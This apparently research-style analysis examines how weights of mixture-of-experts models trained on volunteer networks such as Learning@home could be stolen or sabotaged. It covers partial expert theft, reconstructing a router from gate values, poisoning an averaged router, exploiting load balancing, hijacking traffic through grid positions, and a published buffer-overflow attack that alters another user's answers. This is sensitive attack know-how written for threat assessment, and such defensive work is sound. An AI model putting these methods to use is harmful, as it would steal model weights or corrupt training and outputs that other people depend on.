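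A thief with a random half of the experts has about a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of having all ten of DeepSeek-R1's super experts. With 90% of the experts, the chance is 35%. But Su and colleagues removed all ten together, so it is unclear how much missing one or two would hurt the model. Some of the ten may also be shared experts, which this thief already has. Su and colleagues count 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, which equals 61 × 257, so their total seems to include one shared expert per layer.

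Super experts may also explain why perplexity varied so widely across Zeng and colleagues' random draws. With a quarter of DeepSeek-MoE-16B's experts removed, it ranged from 10.7 to 31.6. A draw that removed a super expert would do far more harm than one that didn't, although Zeng and colleagues didn't check for this.

Super experts are easy to find, which helps a thief. Su and colleagues found them in the same places whatever text they used, and fine-tuning didn't move them. If a network is fine-tuning an open model, anyone can find its super experts in the public version first.

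### How a thief could choose experts

A thief who also runs a trainer could use REAP's score to rank the experts without having any of their weights, and so wouldn't have to rely on luck. The score needs only an expert's gate values and the lengths of its output vectors, and a Learning@home trainer has both.

Identifying the important experts takes little data if the thief wants a model for one subject. Dong and colleagues found that 25 examples identified 99% of the experts that matter for coding. Since Hivemind hosts can pick their experts, the thief could then try to host the highest-ranked ones first. Keeping half of DeepSeek-V3's experts would mean collecting 7,424 of them, which would take about 620 batches on a 12 GB card that holds a dozen at a time. The thief would also need a network that passes trained weights to new hosts.

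The "chosen experts" column in the table above applies better to this thief than the random column, which fits hosts with no access to a trainer. Most volunteers in a network training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would lack that access.

### Repairing the gaps with more training

A model that is missing experts can sometimes be partly repaired with little training. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) describes a model pruned for coding and then trained on 1,863 answers from the original model. The training changed only the router and shared parts, not the remaining experts. The score on one coding test rose from 78.7% to 84.1%, recovering 52% of the points lost to pruning. On another test, the training recovered 23% of the loss. A thief could collect such answers wherever the original model is available to the public, though a random set of experts would be a worse starting point than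 the pruned model.

Other methods estimate what the missing experts would have added. *GEAR²* (2026) uses the outputs of experts that are running for the same token, plus a small correction that takes 64 steps to train. It beat REAP in every setting on five models of 16 to 106 billion parameters. But the correction is trained using the original model, as is Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' adjustment of the remaining weights, so to use either method, a thief would have to save the missing experts' outputs while the network was still running.

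With a larger budget, the thief can continue training. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shrank an 80-billion-parameter model to 23 billion by removing a quarter of its layers, a quarter of the width of its activations and half of its experts. They then trained the smaller model on 120 billion tokens and compared it with a model of the same shape that started from random weights.

| Model | Average of eight tests |
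|---|---|
| Original, 80 billion parameters | 82.7 |
| Pruned, trained with help from the original model | 73.5 |
| Pruned, trained on text alone | 70.0 |
| Random starting weights, trained with help from the original model | 61.7 |

The third row is closest to the thief's position. Training from partial weights on ordinary text gave a better model than training from random weights with the original model as a teacher. The 120 billion tokens are less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, but it is unknown whether so few would repair a model of V3's size.

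In a separate test, Tang and colleagues removed experts by several different methods and trained each version on 400 billion tokens, and the versions ended up about equally good. This suggests that the choice of which experts to remove matters less after long training. A model with randomly chosen experts might catch up too, but they didn't test one. Tseng and colleagues still saw a difference between HOPE and REAP after only a billion tokens of fine-tuning.

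A thief could also fill each gap with a copy of a surviving expert. The router has a row of weights for every expert, including missing ones, so the thief could copy the surviving expert whose row is most similar to the missing expert's. The copy would keep the missing expert's gate value, leaving an error of gⱼ(x) (fⱼ(x) − f_c(x)), where fⱼ is the missing expert and f_c is the copied one.

Nobody seems to have tested copying by itself. The nearest evidence comes from merging, which replaces a group of experts with one averaged expert that takes over their combined gate values. In Lasby and colleagues' tests on models other than the two largest, halving the number of experts by merging lowered coding scores by more than 20%, compared with 6.9% for REAP. Averaging also damages the surviving experts, so copying might do less harm, but these results give no reason to expect copying to work better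 than letting the router use the next-ranked expert.

### Models trained to run with fewer experts

Some training methods can make a partial copy of a model more useful. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in which all tokens of a document must share a limited pool of experts. Experts that handle the same subject therefore learn to work as a group. With only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, the model lost about one percentage point, while an ordinary model trained on the same data lost 10. With 12.5%, they lost 3 and 15 points, respectively.

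Hivemind's layer goes further by routing whole texts. If its experts also form groups by subject, a thief who had the group for one subject would have a usable model for that subject. A random quarter of the experts would probably contain parts of many groups, and Wang and colleagues' result doesn't show how well a model made from those parts would work.

Ryabinin and Gusev expect random failures during training to make experts overlap. That overlap would also help a thief who stole only some of the experts, but no one appears to have measured how well a model trained this way performs after permanently losing a quarter or half of them.

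EMO suggests that the benefit may be limited. When Wang and colleagues trained with pools of only one size, the model did poorly with any other size, so they varied the size at random. A network whose experts fail 10% of the time during training might likewise tolerate losing about 10% of them but still break down when half are missing.

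## The router as a target

DeepSeek-V3's 58 routers have 106 million weights in total. At two bytes each, the weights take up 213 MB, which a 100-megabit connection can transfer in 17 seconds, compared with 29 hours for the experts. Each expert is a complete feed-forward network, and the router holds only one vector for it. But according to *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), the router fully determines which experts contribute to a token. A thief therefore needs a router to use stolen experts, and anyone who can change the router can redirect tokens without changing an expert.

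Every Learning@home trainer has a copy, so keeping the router secret could only hinder volunteers who host experts but can't run a trainer.

### Using experts without a router

Someone with DeepSeek-V3's experts and shared layers but no router would have to pick 8 of 256 experts at every layer. Each layer has about 410 trillion possible combinations, and a random pick would include at least one of the right experts less than a quarter of the time.

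Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, measured how bad routing affects a small model with 746 million parameters and 32 experts per layer. They replaced each token's highest-ranked experts with those in the middle of the ranking. The loss rose from 3.187 to 7.249, which is an increase in perplexity from 24 to about 1,400. They also trained a version to cope better with imperfect routing, but its loss still rose to 7.071.

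Shared experts make a model less dependent on its router. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that replacing learned routing with random routing in the early and middle layers raised perplexity much less in a model with shared experts than in one without them. DeepSeek-V3 has a shared expert in each of its 58 expert layers, so rough routing might be good enough for a thief in some layers, though probably not in all of them at once.

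A router copied some time before the experts is far better than none, because it would probably still work, with some loss of quality. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained with eight experts per token and the other apparently with a number that varied between six and ten. Their routers disagreed on an average of only about 0.57 experts per token, out of eight. Putting the second version's router into the first improved the first, but not to the level of the complete second version. The reverse swap made the second version worse.

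### Reconstructing a router from its choices

A project could try to keep the router secret by running it on a trusted machine. Trainers would send every activation to that machine and get back a list of experts to call. For DeepSeek-V3, this would add 58 vectors per token, or 0.8 MB, only 6% of the forward traffic. But one site would have to receive all of it, about 250 gigabits per second if a hundred thousand PCs took ten months to train on a trillion tokens, as in the earlier estimate.

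The router's matrix probably wouldn't stay secret for long either. Expert i's score is rᵢ·x, the dot product of its row in the matrix and the activation. If the trusted machine returned every score, a trainer could solve for the whole matrix after 7,168 linearly independent activations, one for each number in a row.

Suppose the machine returns only the chosen experts and their gate values. If it computes the gate values with a softmax, any two of them reveal the difference between two scores:

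ln(gᵢ / gⱼ) = (rᵢ − rⱼ)·x

A thief needs only the differences between the router's rows, because adding the same vector to every row would change all the scores equally and affect neither the choice of experts nor the gate values. A softmax router with 256 experts and activations as long as DeepSeek-V3's (7,168 values) has 255 × 7,168, or about 1.8 million, unknown differences per layer. Each token supplies seven independent equations at each layer, so about 261,000 tokens could be enough, roughly the text of two or three novels. Rarely used experts would require more tokens.

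A thief could train a copy of the router on its choices alone. Each token's choices show which eight of the 256 experts scored highest, and predicting them from the activation is an ordinary classification problem. The choices don't reveal the scale of the scores, since doubling every router weight makes the gate values more uneven without changing the ranking. However, the thief could try several scales and keep the one that lets the model predict text best.

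Owners of expert servers can do something similar without running a trainer. In Learning@home's backward call, each chosen expert receives the layer's gradient multiplied by that expert's gate value. If an owner hosts two experts in the same layer and both receive the same token, the owner can match the two requests because they contain the same activation. The ratio of the two gradients' lengths is then the ratio of the gate values, which gives one equation of the kind above.

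The owner would need 7,168 tokens that went to both experts. With random routing in a layer like DeepSeek-V3's, one token in 1,166 would go to both, so the owner would have to wait for about 8.4 million tokens to pass through the network. That is a tiny part of a large training run, so the router would probably change little in the meantime. The method gives the owner only the differences between the router rows for its own experts, which is enough because it only has to choose between those experts. The method fails if trainers use unrelated routers, and nobody appears to have tried it.

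### Retraining a router over stolen experts

A thief with no record of the router's choices could train a new router on ordinary text while leaving the experts unchanged. The best evidence on how much training this would take comes from Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Is Retraining-Free Enough?*. They compressed the experts of Qwen3-30B by six methods, each to 62.5% of their original number or size. They then trained only the router, which is 0.04% of this model, to reproduce the original model's next-token probabilities.

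This took about two hours and at most 3,000 passages of 512 tokens, or 1.5 million tokens. The table gives scores in percent on grade-school math and a coding test, where the original model scored 86.3 and 93.9.

| Compression method | Math before | Math after | Coding before | Coding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAP (removes experts) | 88.0 | 88.3 | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| CFES (removes experts) | 62.1 | 66.5 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
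| MoBE (shrinks experts) | 80.1 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| TD-MoE (shrinks experts) | 80.5 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| HC-SMoE (merges experts) | 73.4 | 75.0 | 88.4 | 89.6 |
| M-SMoE (merges experts) | 53.3 | 55.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Retraining the router helped in most cases, but usually by only a few points. It helped much less in Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer. Hyeon and Do point out that Mixtral's router has only 28 pairs of experts to choose from, while Qwen3's has 1.4 trillion sets of eight.

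The same amount of training on DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or six hours on a volunteer's card that performs 10 trillion per second. The thief's main problem would be finding 1.3 terabytes of memory for the experts. But Hyeon and Do started from a working router and had the original model as a teacher. A thief who starts with random routing would get poor results from every layer at first, and training gives the router no information about experts it doesn't pick. Even if this took a thousand times more text, that would be 1.5 billion tokens, only 0.01% of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

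The thief could also initialize the router with something better than random numbers. *UNITE* (2026), which combines several specialist models into one, computes the new router's starting values from the experts' weights. It takes two matrices from each expert, subtracts the average of those matrices across all experts, and computes that expert's router row from what is left. It then trains the router with the rest of the model frozen. An owner who has logged activations could instead set each expert's row to the average activation that expert received.

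Training data can also come from trying different experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) runs alternative sets of experts in the last layer for tokens that the model predicts badly. It measures the loss for each set and adjusts only that layer's router, raising the scores of the experts that gave a lower loss. The method needs the experts and some text, but no record of the original routing choices.

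*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) combines up to five separately trained experts in one model and uses 5% of the training data for the router. Five experts are much easier to tell apart than 256, so this doesn't show that the same share would be enough for a model like DeepSeek-V3.

Training a router can't supply knowledge that the experts lack. In *Routing by Analogy* (2026), training only the router of the OLMoE model gave a score of 45.7% on a general knowledge test, close to the 46.2% from broader fine-tuning. The gap was wider on medical exam questions, at 31.6% compared with 38.3%. This limitation matters more for a thief who is missing experts than for one who has them all.

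No published test seems to cover deleting the whole router of a model with hundreds of experts per layer and training a new one, so the cost of doing this is uncertain. Even so, a project shouldn't rely on a secret router to protect experts that thieves already have.

### A separate router for each participant

If every participant trains its own router, as in PC-MoE, there is no single copy to steal. Zhang and colleagues argue that the parties can't infer each other's routers because nobody sends the weights. But if the hosts receive gradients scaled by gate values, as in Learning@home, two colluding hosts could compare the gradients as described above.

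PC-MoE's eight routers don't make stolen experts much safer, since a thief needs only one of them to use the experts. The routers also start from the same weights, so a thief who has the starting model already has a router that roughly fits the experts.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) divides the router among data owners. Each owner trains one expert alongside a frozen public model, together with that expert's router row, which starts as the average embedding of some of the owner's documents. Stacking the rows into a matrix gives the full model's router. Because the owners never train their experts together, no row has been trained against another owner's row. The design therefore adds a negative correction to each private expert's score, so that the router picks that expert only when its uncorrected score is clearly higher than the public expert's.

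The combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41% over 31 tests. This shows that a usable router doesn't have to come from joint training, at least when a few experts cover clearly different subjects such as news, code and math. Withholding a row would also probably achieve little. Shi and colleagues describe an optional step that tunes the rows on public text that resembles each owner's data but is less than 1% of its size, and a thief could create a missing row the same way.

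### Redirecting tokens with a changed router

A trainer that changes only its own router misdirects only its own text, although the experts it calls still learn from that text. To redirect other people's tokens, it has to change their routers too, and averaging gives it a way to do so. Suppose n trainers average their routers with equal weight and the honest ones all submit the matrix R. If the hostile trainer wants the average to be R*, it submits

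R + n(R* − R)

The other n − 1 copies of R then cancel, and the average is exactly R*. With 100 trainers, the submitted change is 100 times larger than the intended one, which a simple check could detect. The attacker could instead make small changes over many rounds.

Lowering an expert's score starves it of tokens and hence of gradients, so it stops learning while the rest of the model keeps changing. Raising the score can overload the expert's server. In a layer like DeepSeek-V3's, an expert that receives every token gets 32 times its normal traffic. A server already at full capacity could then answer only about 3% of the requests.

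An attacker could also draw tokens to an expert on its own machine, either to read the activations or to influence the layer's output. A router like Kimi K3's makes reading the activations especially easy, because its correction terms affect which experts are chosen but not their gate values. Raising one correction term far enough would send the attacker every token at that layer instead of one in 56. If the expert's uncorrected score was low, its gate value would stay low too, so the model's answers would change little and users might not notice.

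### Drawing traffic without changing the router

In Learning@home, an attacker may not need to change the router. Hivemind hosts can choose their experts' grid positions, and a new expert immediately gets the scores of its row and column, before any training.

In the earlier example with six experts, row 2 scored 2.0 and column 3 scored 3.0, but the cell where they cross was empty, so the trainer chose ffn.3.5 and ffn.2.6, with scores of 3.0 and 2.8. If an attacker registers an expert as ffn.2.3, it scores 5.0 and ranks first, with ffn.3.5 second. The softmax gives the new expert a gate value of 0.88, so an untrained or hostile expert would supply most of the layer's output for that input.

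Anyone who runs a trainer can compute these scores for large amounts of text and look for empty cells in popular rows and columns. The router would learn to avoid a useless expert, but lowering the score of ffn.2.3 also lowers the scores of the honest experts in row 2 and column 3. A project could prevent this particular trick by assigning positions at random.

### How load balancing limits steering

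Load balancing also works against some of these attacks. Teng and colleagues describe two common methods. The first is the penalty for uneven use, which they write as

L = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that use expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average gate value over all tokens. With 256 experts, top-8 routing and perfect balance, L is 8. If one expert receives every token with a gate value of 1/8 and the others share the rest equally, L rises to about 38. Teng and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.001, so this increase would add only 0.03 to a loss of around 3, and training would counteract the attack only weakly.

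The second method adjusts a correction term bᵢ after each batch:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

The term falls by u if the expert received more tokens than average and rises by u if it received fewer. Teng and colleagues tested u values of 0.001 and 0.01. If an attacker raised one expert's score by 1, the rule would take 1,000 batches to reverse the change with the smaller value and 100 with the larger.

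On an open network, attackers could exploit the second rule. Suppose all trainers use the same correction terms and compute them from their combined traffic. Hostile trainers could send tokens to an honest expert until those tokens alone put its load above average. The rule would then lower that expert's score after every batch, until honest trainers stopped sending it tokens. In a layer like DeepSeek-V3's, this takes just over 1/32 of all tokens. Each token goes to eight experts, so the attacker could do this to almost eight experts per layer at once. In general, an attacker with a tenth of the tokens could cut off honest traffic to about a tenth of the experts, which would then learn only from the attacker's inputs. If trainers report their own counts, the attacker could lie about them instead of sending the tokens.

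Neither method checks which tokens an expert receives. An attacker could change a router row so that its expert gets more medical text and less of everything else, while its total load stays the same. Load balancing wouldn't react, because every expert would still have its usual share of tokens.

Learning@home's developers recommend load balancing but leave it to each project. Ryabinin and Gusev mention a balancing penalty to spread work evenly over volunteers' computers. In Hivemind's documentation, the layer variant that sends each input to one expert has a utilization_alpha setting, apparently for tracking how evenly the experts are used, but the standard layer lists no such setting. No published test of deliberate traffic steering in a network like this has turned up, so these attacks are inferred from the routing rules.

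### The buffer-overflow attack

One related attack has been demonstrated on a real model, although in a contrived setting. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that one user's input could change the answer to another user's question. Servers process questions from several users together in a batch. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can accept from a batch, for example to

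kCN / n

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts and C is a safety margin. With C = 1, each expert has just enough room for a perfectly balanced load. When an expert is full, later tokens skip it. An attacker whose tokens come earlier in the batch can therefore fill the expert that someone else's question needs.

Hayes and colleagues tested this on Mixtral, which normally doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process, so they added a limit of 38. Each batch had eight prompts of 12 tokens. The last was the question "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", and the attacker controlled the other seven. At first, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The attacker repeatedly replaced random tokens and kept the changes that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, leaving no room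 there for the question, and "1" became the most likely answer.

The attack worked with C at 0.8 and 1.6 but failed at 2 and above, and it failed when the victim's question came first in the batch. When the same hostile prompts were used against two similar sums, they changed the model's answer to only one of them. In practice, an attacker would have to place their prompts ahead of the victim's question in the same batch and see the model's output probabilities for that question. Hayes and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept and say it is unclear whether it threatens models in real use. Their suggested defenses include removing the capacity limit, raising it, and shuffling each batch.

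Current models have this flaw only if the software running them still sets a tight limit. Mixtral's standard version doesn't, and DeepSeek says V3 drops no tokens in training or in use. Other models need to be checked individually, because mixture-of-experts layers don't require the limit and developers choose whether to set one.

Learning@home's expert servers have no fixed quota per batch, but they have a similar weakness because their connections are slow and trainers may stop waiting for an answer. A server with a 100-megabit connection can receive about 870 activations of DeepSeek-V3's length per second. An attacker with an equally fast connection could use up that capacity by sending junk. Other trainers would then continue without the expert or, under Hivemind's default settings, might wait for it indefinitely. Unlike Hayes and colleagues' attacker, this one doesn't need to share a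 batch with the victim or search for special inputs.

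## The shared layers as a target

The value of stealing the shared layers depends on what the designers put into the experts. In Learning@home's language model, Ryabinin and Gusev made each expert a complete transformer layer with its own attention, so the inputs share little beyond the word vectors, the output layer and the router. If the model uses one vector of 200 numbers for each of the roughly 33,000 different words in WikiText-2, the vectors have about 6.7 million weights, or 6% of the model. This is a larger share than the 2.5% in DeepSeek-V3, but the vectors contain little more than information about which words are related, and nothing in the shared part can combine them into a sentence.

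DeepSeek-V3, like most current models, keeps attention outside the experts. Every token needs its 17 billion shared weights, which include the attention of all 61 layers and take up 34 GB at 16 bits each. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that shared experts are optional and that Qwen3-235B-A22B has none. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one per layer. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) counted 2.4 billion weights in its attention, embeddings and shared experts, or 7% of the model. These weights take up 4.9 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card.

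### Why one dishonest trainer is enough

The simplest arrangement is to give every trainer a full copy of the shared layers. Attention combines each token with all the earlier ones, and a full copy lets a trainer keep the intermediate results for a whole text in one place. But the copies diverge as the trainers update them, so the trainers have to average them regularly.

Hivemind's averaging tool does this in small groups. Suppose 256 trainers form a square of 16 rows and 16 columns. In the first round, the trainers in each row average their weights, so the whole row has the same copy. In the second round, the trainers in each column average their 16 different copies, which gives all 256 trainers the overall average. Three rounds would be enough for 4,096 trainers. Real groups are less regular, but according to the documentation, the number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of the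 number of trainers.

In the usual method, each member of a group averages one sixteenth of the weights and sends the result to the others. For DeepSeek-V3's shared layers, every trainer uploads about 64 GB per round, which takes eight and a half minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

A dishonest trainer can get the shared layers in two ways. One is the download for new trainers, which also includes the optimizer's running averages and so makes it easier to continue training later. Hivemind's allow_state_sharing setting lets a trainer stop offering this download. If every trainer did so, however, newcomers couldn't get the current weights, which Hivemind's tutorial says they need before they can contribute.

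The other way to get the shared layers is to take part in the averaging, which is meant to give every member the result. The tool has a mode for what its documentation calls a "freeloader", which accepts no incoming connections and tries to fetch weights from others. Encrypting each trainer's contribution, as federated learning does, would hide the individual copies but not the average.

Either way, the thief gets all the shared layers at once and from a single point in training, unlike experts collected over weeks. If each trainer has a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 63% with 100 trainers and above 99.99% with 1,000. On an open network, the thief can simply sign up as a trainer. The main barrier is the 240 GB of memory needed to train the shared layers. This requirement also means that a project would have fewer trainers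 than expert hosts, and might be able to check who they are.

### Other ways to host the shared layers

A single trusted operator could run all the shared layers and leave only the experts to volunteers. Volunteers would then hold none of the shared weights, but all the traffic between the shared layers and the experts would pass through one site. At 33.3 MB per token, processing a trillion tokens in the ten months estimated earlier would require about 10 terabits per second. Compression as strong as Orion-100B's, if it worked here, would reduce this to around 160 gigabits per second.

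The arithmetic is much less of a problem. Training the shared layers on a trillion tokens takes about 10²³ operations, excluding the part of attention that depends on text length. Nine data-center cards could do this in ten months if each sustained 400 trillion operations per second. The volunteers mainly provide memory, since training the experts takes 9.2 terabytes, as much as 115 cards with 80 GB each. An operator who can afford a 10-terabit connection might find it easier to rent those cards than to use volunteers.

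Several vetted trainers could share the load. With 20, each would need about 500 gigabits per second of bandwidth, and any one of them could still leak everything. Secure hardware might let a project trust the machines without trusting their owners.

The shared layers could also be divided into layer shards. In DeepSeek-V3, the attention, shared expert and router of one expert layer need about 3.3 GB for training, so a 12 GB card could hold these parts for three layers. Twenty such cards would cover the 58 expert layers, and three more would cover the first three layers. The embedding and the output matrix need 13 GB each, so each would need a larger card. A thief would then need 25 pieces instead of one.

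Passing activations along this chain adds only about 0.7 MB per token, or 2% of the traffic the experts already generate. But the chain needs spare copies of each piece to survive a failure, and each copy gives thieves another chance to steal it. The hosts would also receive activations for every token, as hosts of any layer shard do.

If each party keeps its own copy of the shared layers, as in PC-MoE, no party has to send updated shared weights to another. Each copy then learns only from its own party's data, and every party still needs enough memory for all the shared layers. This protects each party's learned shared weights against the other parties, but it doesn't stop a dishonest party from using its own complete copy.

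### Turning the experts down

To use the shared layers alone, a thief would have to switch off every routed expert. In each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 expert layers, a token would then pass through one feed-forward network, the shared expert, instead of nine. There appears to be no published test of this on a large model, but several experiments have tested something similar.

The most informative is Chen and Yao's, although they designed it for a different purpose. They wanted to save computing power by using fewer experts per token, and found that the usual way of doing so makes the remaining experts too strong. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B normally runs eight of the 256 experts in each layer and scales their gate values to add up to 1. Chen and Yao instead divided the gate values by the total probability of a larger set of experts, which weakens the experts' combined contribution:

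wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ, for j among the k₂ highest-scoring experts

Here pᵢ is the router's probability for expert i. The larger k₂ is, the less the experts add to the output. The table shows the results with six experts per token. Two of the gate totals are estimates from Chen and Yao's averages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| k₂ | Total of the gate values | MMLU score | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
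|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model (eight experts) | 1 | 81.7% | 6.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 79.1% | 6.9 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 80.6% | 6.5 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 82.4% | 6.8 |
| 32 | about 0.41 | not reported | 8.2 |
| 256 | about 0.16 | 54.2% | 30.3 |

The model does well with its experts at about 60% of their normal strength, but its performance drops sharply somewhere between 40% and 16%. Even at 16%, it scores far above the 25% expected from guessing. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, scored 70.9% with its experts below a fifth of their normal strength, compared with 89.5% at full strength. Reducing the experts' strength to zero would presumably do more damage. Longer answers would probably suffer more than these multiple-choice scores.

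The effect also depends on the model. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the same kind of change raised perplexity by only 0.7%. Its experts still matter, since choosing them at random raised perplexity by 2,436%. The change may have had little effect because a later step in each layer rescales the experts' combined output.

### How much the shared layers do without the experts

Some results suggest that models depend heavily on their shared experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) disabled the shared expert in an early DeepSeek model with two billion parameters and ran one more ordinary expert in its place. Performance fell, and the paper concluded that ordinary experts can't replace the shared one. *FastMMoE* (2025) tested DeepSeek-VL2, a model that processes images and text. When the number of experts used for image tokens was halved, the average score stayed at about 72.8. Reducing the shared experts as well caused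 a large decline, especially in reading text in images.

*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* removed experts one at a time from a model with 498 million parameters, and removing a shared expert did far more harm than removing any other. Some of this difference is expected, since each of the other 64 experts in a layer processes only about one token in eleven. But the layer's output also varied about ten times less between random choices of experts than in a model without shared experts, so the shared experts seem to supply most of that output.

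These tests measure how much a model needs its shared experts, but a thief with only the shared layers is missing the other experts. Losing those in one layer may matter little. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of the eight active experts in a single layer of OLMoE. The median increase in loss stayed below 0.02 in every layer tested, although in the last layer loss rose by more than 2.6 on the worst 5% of tokens. Later layers can often compensate for experts missing from one layer, but the thief's copy is missing them from every layer, so it has no intact later layers to compensate.

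The shared layers may also depend on a few experts to work properly. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 58.0% on nine tests without two of its 1,664 experts, and 66.8% without two others from the same layers. The first two were super experts, the kind that Su and colleagues link to attention sinks. If DeepSeek-V3's attention depends on such experts too, the thief's 11.4 billion attention weights would receive inputs quite unlike those they were trained on. OLMoE and another model, Moonlight, had no super experts, so this isn't a problem for every design.

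*DraftExpert* (Han, 2026) tested a less extreme case as part of a method for speeding up text generation. A reduced version of a model, which needs less compute, drafts a few tokens, and the full model then checks which to keep. The reduced version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite had all the shared layers but only the highest-ranked expert for each token in each layer, instead of six. The full model accepted 22.5% of the tokens in four-token drafts. Another test in the paper gives 47.7% for the same setup. The two figures may measure different things. One wrong token normally discards the rest of a draft, so a 49% chance of acceptance per token would result in about 22.5% of drafted tokens being kept.

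Shared layers with no experts would agree with the full model even less often. Their mistakes would also build up, because no full model would correct the text after every few words. A thief with only DeepSeek-V3's shared layers would most likely have a model that retains some facts but produces badly written text, and it would be worth less than the open models anyone can download. The shared layers are more useful as a starting point for training.

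### One new expert per layer

Han also trained replacements for the missing experts. Each layer got one small extra network, the draft expert, while all the original weights stayed fixed. Its first task was to produce what the omitted experts would have added:

m = y − S(x) − g₁(x) f₁(x)

Here y is the full layer's output, S(x) comes from the shared experts, and the last term comes from the one expert that still runs. Further training the draft experts to reproduce the full model's next-token predictions and routing choices raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 85.0% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 21.8% to 83.0% in Moonlight, which has the same number of experts. One small network per layer can therefore replace much of what five experts contribute to each token, at least for predicting the next few words of chats, summaries and simple math or programming answers.

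This could help a dishonest trainer in Learning@home. The trainer already has the inputs and outputs of every expert layer from its normal work, so it could train one stand-in per layer, which would take far less compute than approximating 14,848 experts separately. If each stand-in were as large as one DeepSeek-V3 expert, the 58 stand-ins would have 2.6 billion weights in total.

The resulting model would be smaller and weaker than the original. Han's version could still use the best of 64 experts in each layer, while the thief's stand-in would have to replace all eight experts chosen for each token from 256. No one has tested how good such a copy would be.

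### FlexOlmo

A thief without the original experts could try to train new ones. The most relevant evidence comes from FlexOlmo, the model whose router Shi and colleagues divided among data owners. They designed it for organizations, such as hospitals and banks, that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data and to be able to withdraw their contribution later.

The public model is an ordinary dense model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Every data owner gets this model and builds a version with two experts per layer, both copied from its feed-forward network. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, then trains the other copy on 50 billion tokens of private data. Because the frozen copy keeps running alongside it, the new expert learns to work with the public model, and so indirectly with experts that other owners train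 in the same way.

The combined model has eight experts per layer, including the public one, and uses four for each token. It has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active. The four idle experts per layer therefore account for 17 billion, or about 4.25 billion for each owner's expert across all layers, which leaves about 3 billion for the shared layers.

Shi and colleagues simulated the seven data owners. The average score on their 31 tests rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one, an increase of 24%, so they must have averaged the gains in some other way to get their figure of 41%. A smaller experiment with only the public, math, code and educational experts shows which parts of the method matter.

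| Model | General knowledge | Math | Code | Average of 24 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Separate dense models, outputs combined | 59.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, experts trained without the frozen copy | 55.5 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 58.1 | 51.5 | 18.2 | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Joint training on all the data, same computing power | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
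| Joint training on all the data, twice the computing power | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

Separate training did slightly better than joint training with the same computing power, though worse than joint training with twice as much. Without the frozen copy, the experts drifted apart and the math score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

The method also worked with a stronger public model already trained on four trillion tokens. Adding a math expert and a code expert raised its average score from 43.1 to 52.8, while ordinary further training with the same computing power raised it to 49.8. But the combined model needs 2.5 times as much arithmetic to produce an answer.

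Withdrawing a contribution is simple. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. They also tried to extract training text by giving the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 math documents. The model continued 0.7% of them almost word for word, compared with 1.6% for a dense model trained on the same math data and 0.1% for a model not trained on it.

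### Training replacements for experts

FlexOlmo shows that new experts can fit a fixed set of shared layers without anyone having access to the other experts. A thief could therefore train experts for different subjects one at a time, on different machines, and add each one when it was finished. One expert would take roughly 100 card-days, judging by the three days that 512 H100 cards took to train the public model. Several thieves with the same shared layers could divide the work.

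However, FlexOlmo's public model already worked on its own. Every new expert started as a copy of a working feed-forward network, and the original stayed available whenever the new expert was unsuitable. A thief who had only DeepSeek-V3's shared layers would have neither advantage. The thief could start each new expert as a copy of the layer's shared expert, which has the same shape, but would have to train these copies while the rest of the model worked badly. In SlimQwen, a pruned model learned faster than one with random weights, which is encouraging for a thief, but the pruned model still had half its experts.

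The new experts would also learn only what was in the thief's own data. FlexOlmo's experts add knowledge to the public model, but the method does not recover the knowledge in a missing expert. The thief would need text covering everything the original experts had learned, and might have to train for almost as long as the original project. FlexOlmo does not estimate how much training this would take, and its eight large experts per layer are a much simpler arrangement than 256 small ones. An open model would often be a better starting point, because its experts already fit its shared layers.

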